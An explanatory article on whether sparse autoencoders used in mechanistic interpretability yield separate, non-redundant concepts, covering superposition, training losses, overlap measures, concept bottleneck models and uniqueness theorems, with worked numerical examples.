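# Whether sparse autoencoders produce non-overlapping concepts, and why sparsity alone does not enforce diversity

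## Sparse autoencoders, concept bottlenecks and the hope of separate concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network used to study a larger one. For each input, the larger network computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which a person can interpret individually. The sparse autoencoder turns that vector into a longer list, nearly all zeros. Researchers hope each nonzero entry marks one recognisable property of the input, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally.

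Much of a sparse autoencoder's value depends on its dictionary entries being separate from one another. If two entries mark the same property, or one entry marks a mixture of two, someone reading the list gets a misleading account of the network, and someone editing an entry may change something other than the intended property. Yet the standard training procedure rewards only accurate reconstruction of the original vector and a small number of active entries, so any separation has to arise as a by-product.

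### Activations, directions and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input, which in a language model is a token (a word or part of a word). Each number is the output of one neuron. Neurons tend to respond to unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret an activation by the simplest method, reading one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

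A different approach looks for concepts in directions. A concept here is a property of the input that a person would name and that the network may represent. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation as the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by that concept's strength. Suppose "red" has the direction (1, 0) and "square" has the direction (0, 1). A very red, faintly square input might then produce the activation (3, 0.5), and anyone who knows the two directions can read both strengths from it.

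That convenience depends on the right angle between the directions, and a space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another. Superposition is when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions and varied how often each concept was absent. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

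Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is about 0.31 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0). A concept present at strength 1 therefore registers at 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, even when the neighbouring concepts are absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It matters little when concepts are rare, because two neighbours seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out small false signals. Larger spaces also allow less interference, since the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) notes that directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another when they outnumber the dimensions. Even a perfect list of a network's concepts would therefore contain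 some alignment.

All this remains a hypothesis for large language models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they can also arise in a network with enough neurons for every concept. They regard the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Days of the week, for instance, appear to form a circle in some models, which no single direction captures.

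### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sums of concept directions, it should be possible to work backwards from many activations to the directions and strengths behind them. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two layers. In the notation of the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline at OpenAI (with the symbols simplified here):

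z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The activation is x, and z is the code, which usually has many more entries than x. Each entry of the code is a latent. The matrix E has one row of encoder weights for each latent, which determine how strongly the latent responds. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either zero or positive. The matrix D has one column for each latent, called its decoder direction, which is the vector the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it is positive. Together, the decoder directions form the dictionary. The vectors b and c are learned offsets.

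Training adjusts all of these to lower a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 norm of the code (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), weighted by λ.

A dictionary of three directions in two dimensions shows why the second term is necessary. The directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1.42, 1.42) has at least two exact reconstructions. One uses the first two latents at 1.42 each, and the other uses only the diagonal latent at 2. Reconstruction error is zero for both, but the L1 term favors the second because its code sums to 2 rather than 2.84. Whenever latents outnumber dimensions, many codes fit equally well, and the L1 term favors those with the smallest sum.

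Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term in the loss compares one decoder direction with another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovering a network's true structure as a separate goal from achieving a low loss. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly if its decoder directions densely covered the whole space, yet it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

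The encoder predicts the code for each input in a single pass. Older methods of sparse coding search for the best code for every input, which is too slow for the billions of activations that a language model produces. The encoder's weights need not match the decoder directions. When Neel Nanda replicated the Anthropic work, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction was only 0.5. Bricken and colleagues also noticed that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder weights that pointed further apart, which helped keep similar latents from firing in each other's place.

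*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) follows the earlier Anthropic work in holding every decoder direction at length 1. Without this constraint, training could reduce the L1 term without making fewer latents active. Suppose a latent has the value 2 and a decoder direction of length 1. Doubling the direction's length and halving the value to 1 would leave the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged, but would halve the L1 term. Further stretching could bring the term arbitrarily close to zero.

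### Rules for keeping few latents active

Researchers usually want to limit the L0 of the code, the number of latents active on an input. The code (3, 0.2, 0, 0) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.2. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, works by making small changes that lower the loss, and L0 is almost useless for finding them because it rarely responds to small changes. Shrinking the 0.2 to 0.1 leaves L0 at 2 but lowers L1 to 3.1, so researchers use L1 as a stand-in.

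The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. An example in the paper on gated autoencoders has a single latent with a true value of 1 and a penalty weight λ of 1. The loss for a value z is then (1 − z)² + z. This loss is 1 at the correct value, z = 1, but reaches its minimum of 0.75 at z = ½. Training therefore converges to half the true value, even though a perfect reconstruction was available.

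Gao and colleagues avoid the problem with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest values in the code and sets the rest to zero. This removes the L1 term, so the loss is the reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term described below. With the same number of active latents, their TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than the ReLU baseline. Barez and colleagues report that researchers commonly choose k between 32 and 150.

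A fixed k gives complicated and simple inputs the same number of active latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by applying the limit to a whole batch, so that k is the average number per input. Let k be 2, and let two inputs produce the values (5, 4, 3, 1) and (2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1). TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first input and 2 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both, 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first input gets three active latents and the second gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so the code for an input no longer depends on the other inputs in the batch. JumpReLU autoencoders instead learn a separate threshold for each latent, and gated autoencoders determine whether a latent is active separately from how large its value is.

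Under any of these rules, some latents may stop firing. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they found up to 90% of latents dead. They initialize the encoder weights to match the decoder directions and add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. Bricken and colleagues had instead periodically reset dead latents to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. The size of a dictionary is only an upper limit on the number of concepts it could separate. In one Anthropic autoencoder, 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

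### Concept bottleneck models

Some applications are designed around separate concepts. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that predicts only through named concepts. It computes ŷ = f(g(x)), where g turns the input into a score for each concept and f, typically a linear function, turns those scores into a prediction. A bird classifier might score "red wing" and "hooked beak", then predict the species from those scores alone. If the beak score is wrong, an expert can correct it and get a new prediction.

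Concept bottleneck models traditionally need someone to write the list of concepts before training. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy suffers when the list is not expressive enough. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Position* that sparse autoencoders don't need such a list, because they learn their concepts from data and people name them later. A sparse autoencoder can therefore supply the concepts for a bottleneck model.

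In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) combine sparse autoencoders with concept bottlenecks for image classification. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, and collect the images that activate each latent most strongly. A language model that accepts images then describes what those images have in common, and the method discards low-scoring descriptions. After a further round of selection, the remaining concepts form the bottleneck. Across eleven classification tasks, the resulting model averaged 86.97% accuracy, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier applied directly to the CLIP activations.

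Gong and colleagues select further from the pool because it "may include overlapping or repetitive concepts", and overlap makes it harder to correct predictions by hand. If "red wing" and "crimson wing" are both on the list, each with a score of 1 and a weight of 1 in the final prediction, an expert who sets "red wing" to zero removes only half of the evidence for redness. Gong and colleagues add concepts one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the reconstruction error and rejecting any that is an exact linear combination of those already chosen. So they did not rely on the sparse autoencoder to keep concepts separate. Their test is lenient, though, since two directions that are almost parallel still pass it.

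### From sparse coding to *Towards Monosemanticity*

The expectation that sparsity will separate things is older than language models. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed natural images into sparse combinations of learned patterns, which resembled the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. In the same period, signal-processing researchers represented signals with a few elements from dictionaries that had more elements than the space required. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, later listed sparsity among general assumptions about the world, meaning that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one observation. They saw many of these assumptions as ways to help a learning system disentangle those factors. Peng and colleagues give the modern version of the intuition, that a dataset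 may span a great many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few.

Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons at the site they studied. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent fired. No single neuron responded similarly. The same autoencoder had several other latents for Arabic script, one of which fired on occurrences of the prefix "al-" where the first latent did not.

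Before turning to autoencoders, the Anthropic team tried to build sparsity into the language model itself. They trained models in which few neurons were active at a time, in the extreme case only one. This removed superposition, but individual neurons still mixed concepts. They explained this with an example in which a model has one neuron that is either on or off. There are four equally common concepts, A to D, and exactly one is present and determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has three equally likely tokens to choose from, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always has two equally likely tokens to choose from, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore favors a neuron that mixes concepts, even at the maximum sparsity of a single neuron.

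This result does not carry over directly to sparse autoencoders. The failed experiments constrained a model while it was being trained to predict the next token. A sparse autoencoder is trained afterwards, without changing the model, to minimise squared reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues argue that squared error need not favour mixing, because mixed and unmixed solutions may reach the same loss, and in some cases the unmixed one does better. This removes one known pressure towards mixed units. But when the losses are equal, training does not favour separate concepts either, and the experiments had already shown that a model can have few active units without each unit representing a single concept.

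### The hypothesis as a set of premises

The case for expecting separate concepts from a sparse autoencoder has four steps, each of which supports a different use of the method.

1. An activation is approximately a sum of a few concept directions, each scaled by the strength of its concept. This justifies the linear decoder and the search for a code with few active entries.
2. A code that reconstructs activations accurately with few active latents must use those same directions. This links the loss, which researchers can measure, to the correctness of the dictionary, which in a language model they cannot observe. Mathematical theorems about recovery concern this link.
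3. Each latent therefore stands for one concept. Researchers rely on this when they give a latent a name, and again when they take its silence to mean that the concept is absent.
4. No two latents share a concept. A count of the concepts in a network depends on this, and so does any attempt to change one concept through one latent while leaving the rest alone.

A dictionary can meet either of the last two conditions without meeting the other. If ten latents all represent Arabic script, each represents a single concept, but they duplicate one another. A latent for "red square" and a latent for "blue circle" share no concept, but each blends a colour with a shape. Diversity, the degree to which a dictionary covers different concepts without repeating or blending them, requires both conditions.

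## What it means for two concepts to overlap

A dictionary can lack diversity because it repeats concepts or blends them. Researchers look for these problems by comparing the directions of two latents or the inputs on which they fire, testing how easily one direction can be built from others, or measuring the side effects of changing a concept. These measures often disagree, so a claim that a dictionary's concepts do not overlap means little unless it specifies the kind of overlap.

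### Aligned directions

The most common check compares decoder directions. When the directions have length 1, the cosine similarity of latents i and j is their dot product, dᵢ · dⱼ. A dictionary of 8,192 latents has about 33.5 million pairs, so researchers have to condense these values somehow. One option is to record how close each latent is to its nearest neighbour:

NN(i) = the largest dᵢ · dⱼ over all j ≠ i

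A value near 1 means that another latent adds almost the same vector to the reconstruction. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses a coarser measure called coherence, the largest cosine between any two directions in the whole dictionary. Coherence is 1 whether a single pair of latents is identical or every latent has a duplicate.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, count a pair of latents as redundant when the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. They compare decoder directions because these determine what a latent adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder weights determine when it fires. To check whether latents with similar directions have similar meanings, they had a language model describe each latent from the text that activated it most strongly, then measured how similar the descriptions were.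 Across 95,206 pairs from 136 sparse autoencoders, latents with more similar directions tended to have more similar descriptions (rank correlation 0.42). Similar directions are therefore evidence of a shared meaning, but far from proof. Superposition also makes some similarity between directions unavoidable.

### Latents that fire together

Two latents may also overlap in the inputs that activate them. Suppose latent i fires on Nᵢ of n inputs, latent j fires on Nⱼ, and both fire on B. The Jaccard index divides the number of inputs on which both fire by the number on which at least one does:

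J = B / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ − B)

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses this index to flag potentially redundant latents. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, instead uses the phi coefficient, which corrects for how often the two would coincide by chance:

φ = (nB − NᵢNⱼ) / √(Nᵢ(n − Nᵢ)Nⱼ(n − Nⱼ))

Phi is 1 when two latents always fire together and 0 when they fire together as often as expected by chance. The following invented pairs, in a dataset of 1,000 inputs, show how the measures differ.

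| Pair of latents | Cosine | Inputs for each | Inputs for both | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" and "square", where all red things are square and all square things are red | 0 | 100 and 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| "Red by day" and "red by night", with the same direction | 1 | 100 and 100 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Two common, unrelated concepts | 0 | 900 and 900 | 810 | 0.82 | 0 |
| "Animal" and "dog" | 0.5 | 200 and 20 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

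The common, unrelated concepts have a high Jaccard index only because both are nearly always present. The index is low for "animal" and "dog", even though the "dog" latent never fires without the "animal" latent. Zhang and Wang also compute containment, which captures this relation by dividing B, the number of inputs that activate both latents, by the number that activate each one. All "dog" inputs activate "animal", but only a tenth of "animal" inputs activate "dog".

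In the first row, the latents have perpendicular directions but always fire together, so they can be told apart by their directions but not by when they fire.

The second row is the reverse case, which is possible because the encoder weights need not match the decoder directions. Let an activation have two entries, redness r and light l, where l is 1 by day and −1 by night. One latent computes ReLU(r + 4l − 4) and the other ReLU(r − 4l − 4). For an object with redness 3, the first latent is 3 by day and 0 by night, and the second is 0 by day and 3 by night. They never fire at the same time, and because both have the decoder direction (1, 0), together they reconstruct redness perfectly.

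Real dictionaries contain such pairs. In a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-160M, a small language model, Zhang and Wang found one latent that fired on "they" and another that fired on "he" and "she". Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the two never fired on the same token in a fresh text sample. Among the aligned pairs that Zhang and Wang examined, on average 30% fired on largely the same tokens and 22% on largely separate ones. In the rest, the tokens overlapped partly, or one latent fired mostly on tokens where the other also fired. They call it sharding when latents write nearly the same direction in separate contexts.

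### One latent built from others

Comparing latents two at a time can miss a latent that blends several concepts. If three latents have perpendicular directions for "scientist", "German" and "famous person", and a fourth combines those directions equally, its cosine similarity with each of them is 1/√3, or about 0.58. This is below the 0.7 threshold for redundancy, even though the first three directions reconstruct the fourth exactly. With nine equal parts, each similarity would be about 0.33.

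The example comes from an earlier experiment that Levinson describes, in which a latent for Einstein decomposed into these three parts. To detect such blends, a researcher trains a second, smaller sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. Levinson gave the second autoencoder 1,800 latents to describe 20,480 directions, using an average of eight for each. With so few latents, it has to find components that many directions share. If d̂ᵢ is its reconstruction of dᵢ, Levinson scores how decomposable the latent is by

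pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

where σ² sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows. With σ² = 1, a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a squared error of 0.5 scores 0.61. A squared error of 1, which is what an all-zero reconstruction would leave, scores 0.37.

The number of parts must be limited because, when a dictionary has many more latents than dimensions, the other latents' directions will normally span the whole space, so some combination of them reproduces any given direction. Only a combination of few parts suggests a blend. Even then, a high score is ambiguous, because two duplicate latents are also easy to reconstruct when one component serves for both. Levinson also grants that a blend such as "Einstein" may still be a good use of a dictionary entry.

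### Side effects of changing a concept

For someone who wants to edit a network, the important question is whether a change to one concept disturbs another. Raising latent j by an amount δ moves the activation by δdⱼ. The strength measured along another direction, dᵢ, then changes by

δ(dᵢ · dⱼ)

Neighbouring concepts in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so lowering one by 3 lowers the reading of the other by 0.93. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) tries to keep a change to one concept from affecting others by penalising the squared dot products between decoder directions during training.

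Perpendicular directions prevent this immediate interference, but the rest of the network may still combine the two concepts. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(r + s − 1), where r is the strength of "red" and s the strength of "square". When both are 1, the neuron's value is 1. Setting r to 0 lowers the value to 0, and then removing "square" has no further effect. Setting r to 0 has therefore changed the influence of "square" on the output without changing its strength. To measure side effects fully, a researcher has to change one latent, run the rest of the network, and record what happens to the other concepts.

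The same kind of test can show that two latents have similar effects even if they rarely fire together. In another sparse autoencoder for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang studied a latent that fired on "the" and one that fired on possessives such as "whose". The two had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their firing barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index of 0.019. Zhang and Wang added each direction, at equal strength, to the activations for 18 prompts on which neither latent was active. Both additions raised the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) for "aim" as the next word, by averages of 0.56 and 0.61.

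### One concept per latent, one latent per concept

Zhang and Wang propose five criteria for a dictionary that people can use to explain a network:

- *Monosemanticity*: each latent represents one concept.
- *Non-redundancy*: each concept has one latent.
- *Completeness*: every concept has a latent.
- *No dead units*: every latent represents some concept.
- *Per-input sparsity*: few latents fire on any one input.

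The first four together describe a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. The separate reason for sparsity is that people cannot use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term is clear.

Diversity has two conditions, monosemanticity and non-redundancy. Aligned directions are mainly a sign of redundancy, and easily decomposed directions are mainly a sign that a latent mixes concepts. Two latents firing together doesn't establish redundancy or mixing, because separate concepts may occur together.

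The size of the dictionary also limits which criteria it can meet. With two latents for three concepts, a dictionary must either leave one out or mix two. With four latents, at least one must be dead or repeat a concept. Zhang and Wang conclude that a one-to-one match requires the right number of latents, but that number depends on how finely someone divides the concepts. One latent for "they" and another for "he" and "she" are redundant if the concept is "third-person pronoun", but correctly separated if "plural pronoun" and "singular pronoun" are different concepts. Zhang and Wang therefore define monosemanticity only for a fixed set of concepts at a stated level of detail.

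Standard training addresses completeness, sparsity and sometimes dead latents, but no term in the loss directly requires monosemanticity or non-redundancy.

### Concepts that need several latents

A one-to-one match also assumes that a single latent can pick out a concept, which is sometimes geometrically impossible. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. They distinguish three levels of success. A latent *detects* a concept if it fires on all of the concept's inputs, even if it also fires on others. It *separates* the concept if it also fires on no other input in the data. It *approximates* the concept if the two sets nearly match across the whole activation space, including regions with no data. The same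 definitions apply to a group of latents, which counts as active only when all its members fire.

A latent with a ReLU encoder fires on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose an activation is a single number, with "cold" at −1, "warm" at 0 and "hot" at 1. Any latent that fires on "warm" also fires on "cold" or "hot", so no single latent can fire on "warm" alone. Two latents can identify "warm" together if one fires above −0.5 and the other below 0.5, because both are then active only on "warm".

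The concept "extreme temperature" covers −1 and 1. Every latent that fires at both points also fires at 0, so no group of latents can separate this concept by firing together.

In the geometric study, Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of both results using convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them. For a finite dataset, one ReLU latent can separate a concept exactly when the convex hull of the concept's inputs does not meet the convex hull of all the other inputs. A group of latents can separate it exactly when no other input lies inside the concept's convex hull. These theorems establish whether suitable latents could exist, but they do not guarantee that training will find them.

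The "warm" example suggests that overlap can be useful. Each latent covers two temperatures, so neither is monosemantic, but the inputs they share identify "warm". Using latents in groups also allows more possible descriptions. Ten latents used alone can represent at most ten concepts, but there are 55 ways to choose one or two of them.

Zhang and colleagues used F1 to score how well the firing of latents matched a concept. F1 combines the share of the concept's inputs that the latents detect with the share of their detections that are correct, and a perfect match scores 1. For an artificial concept surrounded by others, the score rose from 0.41 with one ReLU latent to 0.89 with seven. For photographs of a tench, a kind of fish, it rose from 0.45 with one to 0.77 with five.

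A concept can also need several latents because the dictionary is poor. One trained dictionary scored 0.48 with one latent and nearly 1 with three on an artificial concept that a single latent could have separated. The number of latents needed also depends on the activation rule. Of 15 classes of images and reviews, 13 reached their best ReLU score with several latents. But when Zhang and colleagues compared ReLU and TopK autoencoders together, 12 of the 15 reached their best score with a single TopK latent. Whether a TopK latent fires depends partly on how it ranks against other latents, so it can pick out a more complicated region than a single flat boundary allows.

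One-to-one matches between latents and concepts were rare in a language model. Zhang and colleagues used 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B to look for latents that represent a token's first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. A latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it represented a "b" somewhere near the start. This is a simple spelling task, so the figure may not hold for other kinds of concept. But the "b" example shows how a latent can represent something coherent without matching the concept a person had in mind.

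### How an average can hide duplicates

Even for alignment, the simplest kind of overlap, the result depends on how researchers combine the pairs. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, evaluated concept bottleneck models, including three that use sparse autoencoders to find their concepts. For a dictionary of K directions, they give each latent a disentanglement score:

DI(i) = 1 − (1 / (K − 1)) × the sum over all j ≠ i of max(0, dᵢ · dⱼ)

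The dictionary's score is the average of DI(i) over all latents. Negative cosines count as zero because opposite directions are not duplicates. All three models scored highly, two of them close to 1. Alshami and colleagues conclude that such models learn "highly non-redundant decoder dictionaries".

Random directions would also score highly. In n dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. Replacing the negative values with zero raises the mean to about 1/√(2πn). One of the three models, CFM, has 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions, for which this mean is 0.018, so a random dictionary of that size would score about 0.98. The other two models have 768 dimensions, where a random dictionary would score about 0.99.

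The score also barely responds to duplicates. Start with the random dictionary of 8,192 directions and replace half of them with exact copies of the other half, so that every latent has a duplicate. Each latent's average now includes one cosine of 1 in place of one that averaged 0.018, but that change is spread over 8,191 comparisons:

(1 − 0.018) / 8,191 ≈ 0.00012

The score falls from about 0.98236 to 0.98224, even though half of the dictionary is now redundant. Lowering the score by 0.1 would require more than 800 exact copies of each latent. The dictionary would then contain only about ten different directions and still score about 0.88.

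A nearest-neighbour measure would reveal the duplicates. In the random dictionary, the cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour among the 8,191 others is typically about 0.17. Once every latent has an exact copy, that value is 1 for every latent. The average obscures the duplicates because it combines each latent's similarity to its copy with thousands of much lower similarities.

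An average over all pairs is better suited to detecting a fault that affects the whole dictionary. If every direction leans slightly towards a common one, so that all pairs have a cosine similarity near 0.1, the disentanglement score drops to about 0.9 even with no duplicates. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses a similar average, of absolute cosine similarities, to detect widespread mixing of correlated concepts. In its artificial data, the average was lowest when the number of active latents matched the true number of active concepts. High scores in CBM-Bench are therefore evidence against a strong lean shared by most directions, but not against duplicates. Alshami and colleagues caution that their score measures geometric redundancy and not whether concepts are meaningful, but the calculation above shows that it is a weak test of geometric redundancy too.

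Nearest-neighbour values also need to be checked for dead latents, which never fire. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Some of these autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one autoencoder where the researchers investigated these latents, every such neighbour was dead across more than 250 million tokens. Zhang and Wang exclude latents that never fire in their sample, so they don't count such pairs. CBM-Bench includes the whole dictionary, although in one of its models only 1,257 of 6,144 latents fired on a dataset of bird photographs.

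## When sparsity does separate concepts

Sparsity can lead latents to represent separate concepts even though no term in the loss compares the latents. The argument is that most concepts are rare, so a dictionary that mixes concepts needs a larger code to describe the same inputs. An example with two concepts shows when this argument holds.

### Two rare concepts

Let an activation have two entries, s₁ and s₂, the strengths of two independent concepts. Each concept is present with probability p. Its strength is 0 when absent, and 1 or −1 with equal probability when present. To simplify the arithmetic, latents here may be negative. A sparse autoencoder can get the same effect, with the same L1 penalty, from two latents with opposite directions.

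One dictionary has a separate direction for each concept, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another rotates this pair by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so each of its latents mixes both concepts. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so their losses can differ only in the L1 term.

| Concepts present | Probability | L1, separate | L1, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |
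| One | 2p(1 − p) | 1 | 1.414 |
| Both | p² | 2 | 1.414 |

When only one concept is present, both mixed latents have a size of 0.71. When both are present, one mixed latent has a size of 1.414 and the other is zero, because the two concepts cancel along its direction. Averaging over the rows gives an expected L1 of 2p for the separate dictionary and 1.414(2p − p²) for the mixed one. The separate dictionary has the lower L1 when p is below 2 − √2, or about 0.59. At p = 0.1, the expected L1 is 0.20 for the separate dictionary and 0.27 for the mixed one. At p = 0.8, the values are 1.60 and 1.36. Rotating the directions by an angle between 0 and 45 degrees never gives a lower L1 than both dictionaries, so the L1 term is lowest with either complete separation or complete mixing.

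Most concepts in a language model are far rarer than the threshold of 0.59. Arabic script, for example, made up 0.13% of the tokens that Bricken and colleagues used. The hypothesis is strongest for rare, independent concepts with perpendicular directions, where the L1 penalty is enough to favour separation.

TopK has no L1 term, so the outcome depends on k. If k is 2, both dictionaries reconstruct everything, so training doesn't favor the separate one. If k is 1, the separate dictionary loses a whole concept whenever both are present, for a squared error of 1. The mixed dictionary loses one of its two values of 0.71 whenever a concept is present alone, for a squared error of 0.5. The average errors are p² for the separate dictionary and p(1 − p) for the mixed one, so the separate dictionary has the lower error when p is below ½.

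The directions are perpendicular in both dictionaries, so a check of cosine similarity would give the mixed dictionary a perfect score.

### Concepts that are always present to some degree

Some properties, such as the brightness of an image, are almost never absent. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent and each takes any value between −1 and 1 with equal probability. Each has an average absolute value of 0.5, so the separate dictionary has an average L1 penalty of 1. The mixed dictionary, rotated by 45 degrees, has an average penalty of 0.943, the lowest of any angle. The activations fill a square, and the separate dictionary's penalty is highest at the corners. At (1, 1), its penalty is 2, while the mixed dictionary's is 1.414.

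This explains a neuroscience result that appears to count against sparsity. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation disentangled when each neuron responds to a single factor. An appendix headed "Sparsity does not promote disentanglement" gives the geometric argument above and reports simulations in which small linear networks had to represent six factors. Activity penalties of various strengths failed to separate the factors. But the factors were independent and uniformly distributed, so they were practically never zero, and the data had no sparsity for the penalty to exploit.

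In the same appendix, Whittington and colleagues trained an autoencoder on six categories, exactly one of which was present at a time, and an L1 penalty did separate them. In the two-concept example, mixing lowers the penalty only when both concepts are present, which never happens with exclusive categories. The heading is therefore broader than the evidence, which shows that an L1 penalty separates exclusive factors but not dense, independent ones.

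Whittington and colleagues propose instead that separation comes from keeping neurons' activity non-negative while minimising its energy (the average sum of squared activity). Suppose a neuron computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ from two independent factors distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. Its lowest value is −1.4, so it needs a baseline of 1.4 to stay non-negative. A neuron for e₁ alone needs a baseline of 1. Both have the same variance, but the higher baseline gives the mixed neuron an energy of 2.29, compared with 1.33 for the unmixed one.

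This argument does not extend to sparse autoencoders when concepts are dense, even though ReLU latents cannot be negative either, because it requires each neuron to be a linear function of the factors. A sparse autoencoder can avoid the baseline by using one latent for the positive part of a quantity and another for the negative part. Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample of this form in a corrected version of their paper. Four neurons that mix two factors have a total energy of ⅔, half that of the best linear representation. The unmixed version of this four-neuron code has the same energy, so minimising energy no longer favours separation.

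Even where the theory of Whittington and colleagues applies, it rules out neurons that mix concepts but not duplicates of the same neuron. They note that four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity, carry the same information at the same energy.

### When only one dictionary fits

The rotation example compares one dictionary with its rotated versions. Uniqueness theorems compare the true dictionary with a much wider range of alternatives, including ones whose directions are not perpendicular. These theorems need two main conditions.

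One condition is that if at most k concepts are present at a time, any 2k directions must be linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. Otherwise, two different sets of concepts could produce the same activation. The earlier dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) meets this condition for k = 1, because any two of its directions are independent. It does not meet the condition for k = 2, and the activation (1.42, 1.42) had two exact codes.

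The other condition is that the data contain the concepts in different combinations, which makes features that blend them inefficient. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins a single word for the pair. The word saves effort until a tree appears alone, when the speaker needs another word to subtract the sidewalk. The mathematical version requires every set of K concepts to occur together, with strengths that vary enough to fill the space their directions span.

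Suppose that at most K of M concepts generate each activation exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that any other dictionary needs more than M latents to reconstruct all the activations with at most K latents active at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. This is a strong form of the second premise, that an accurate and sparse code must use the network's own directions.

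The theorem does not, however, derive non-redundancy from sparsity. Its definition of a dictionary already excludes close duplicates. For every code v with at most 2K nonzero entries, a dictionary B has to satisfy

‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where γ is a fixed positive number. Take two latents with cosine similarity c, and let v be 1 for one and −1 for the other. Then ‖Bv‖² is 2 − 2c and ‖v‖² is 2, so c cannot exceed 1 − γ². With γ = 0.5, no pair may have a cosine similarity above 0.75. Standard training imposes no such limit. The theorem also does not cover a dictionary with more latents than there are concepts and the same number active, which is where spare latents could repeat a concept.

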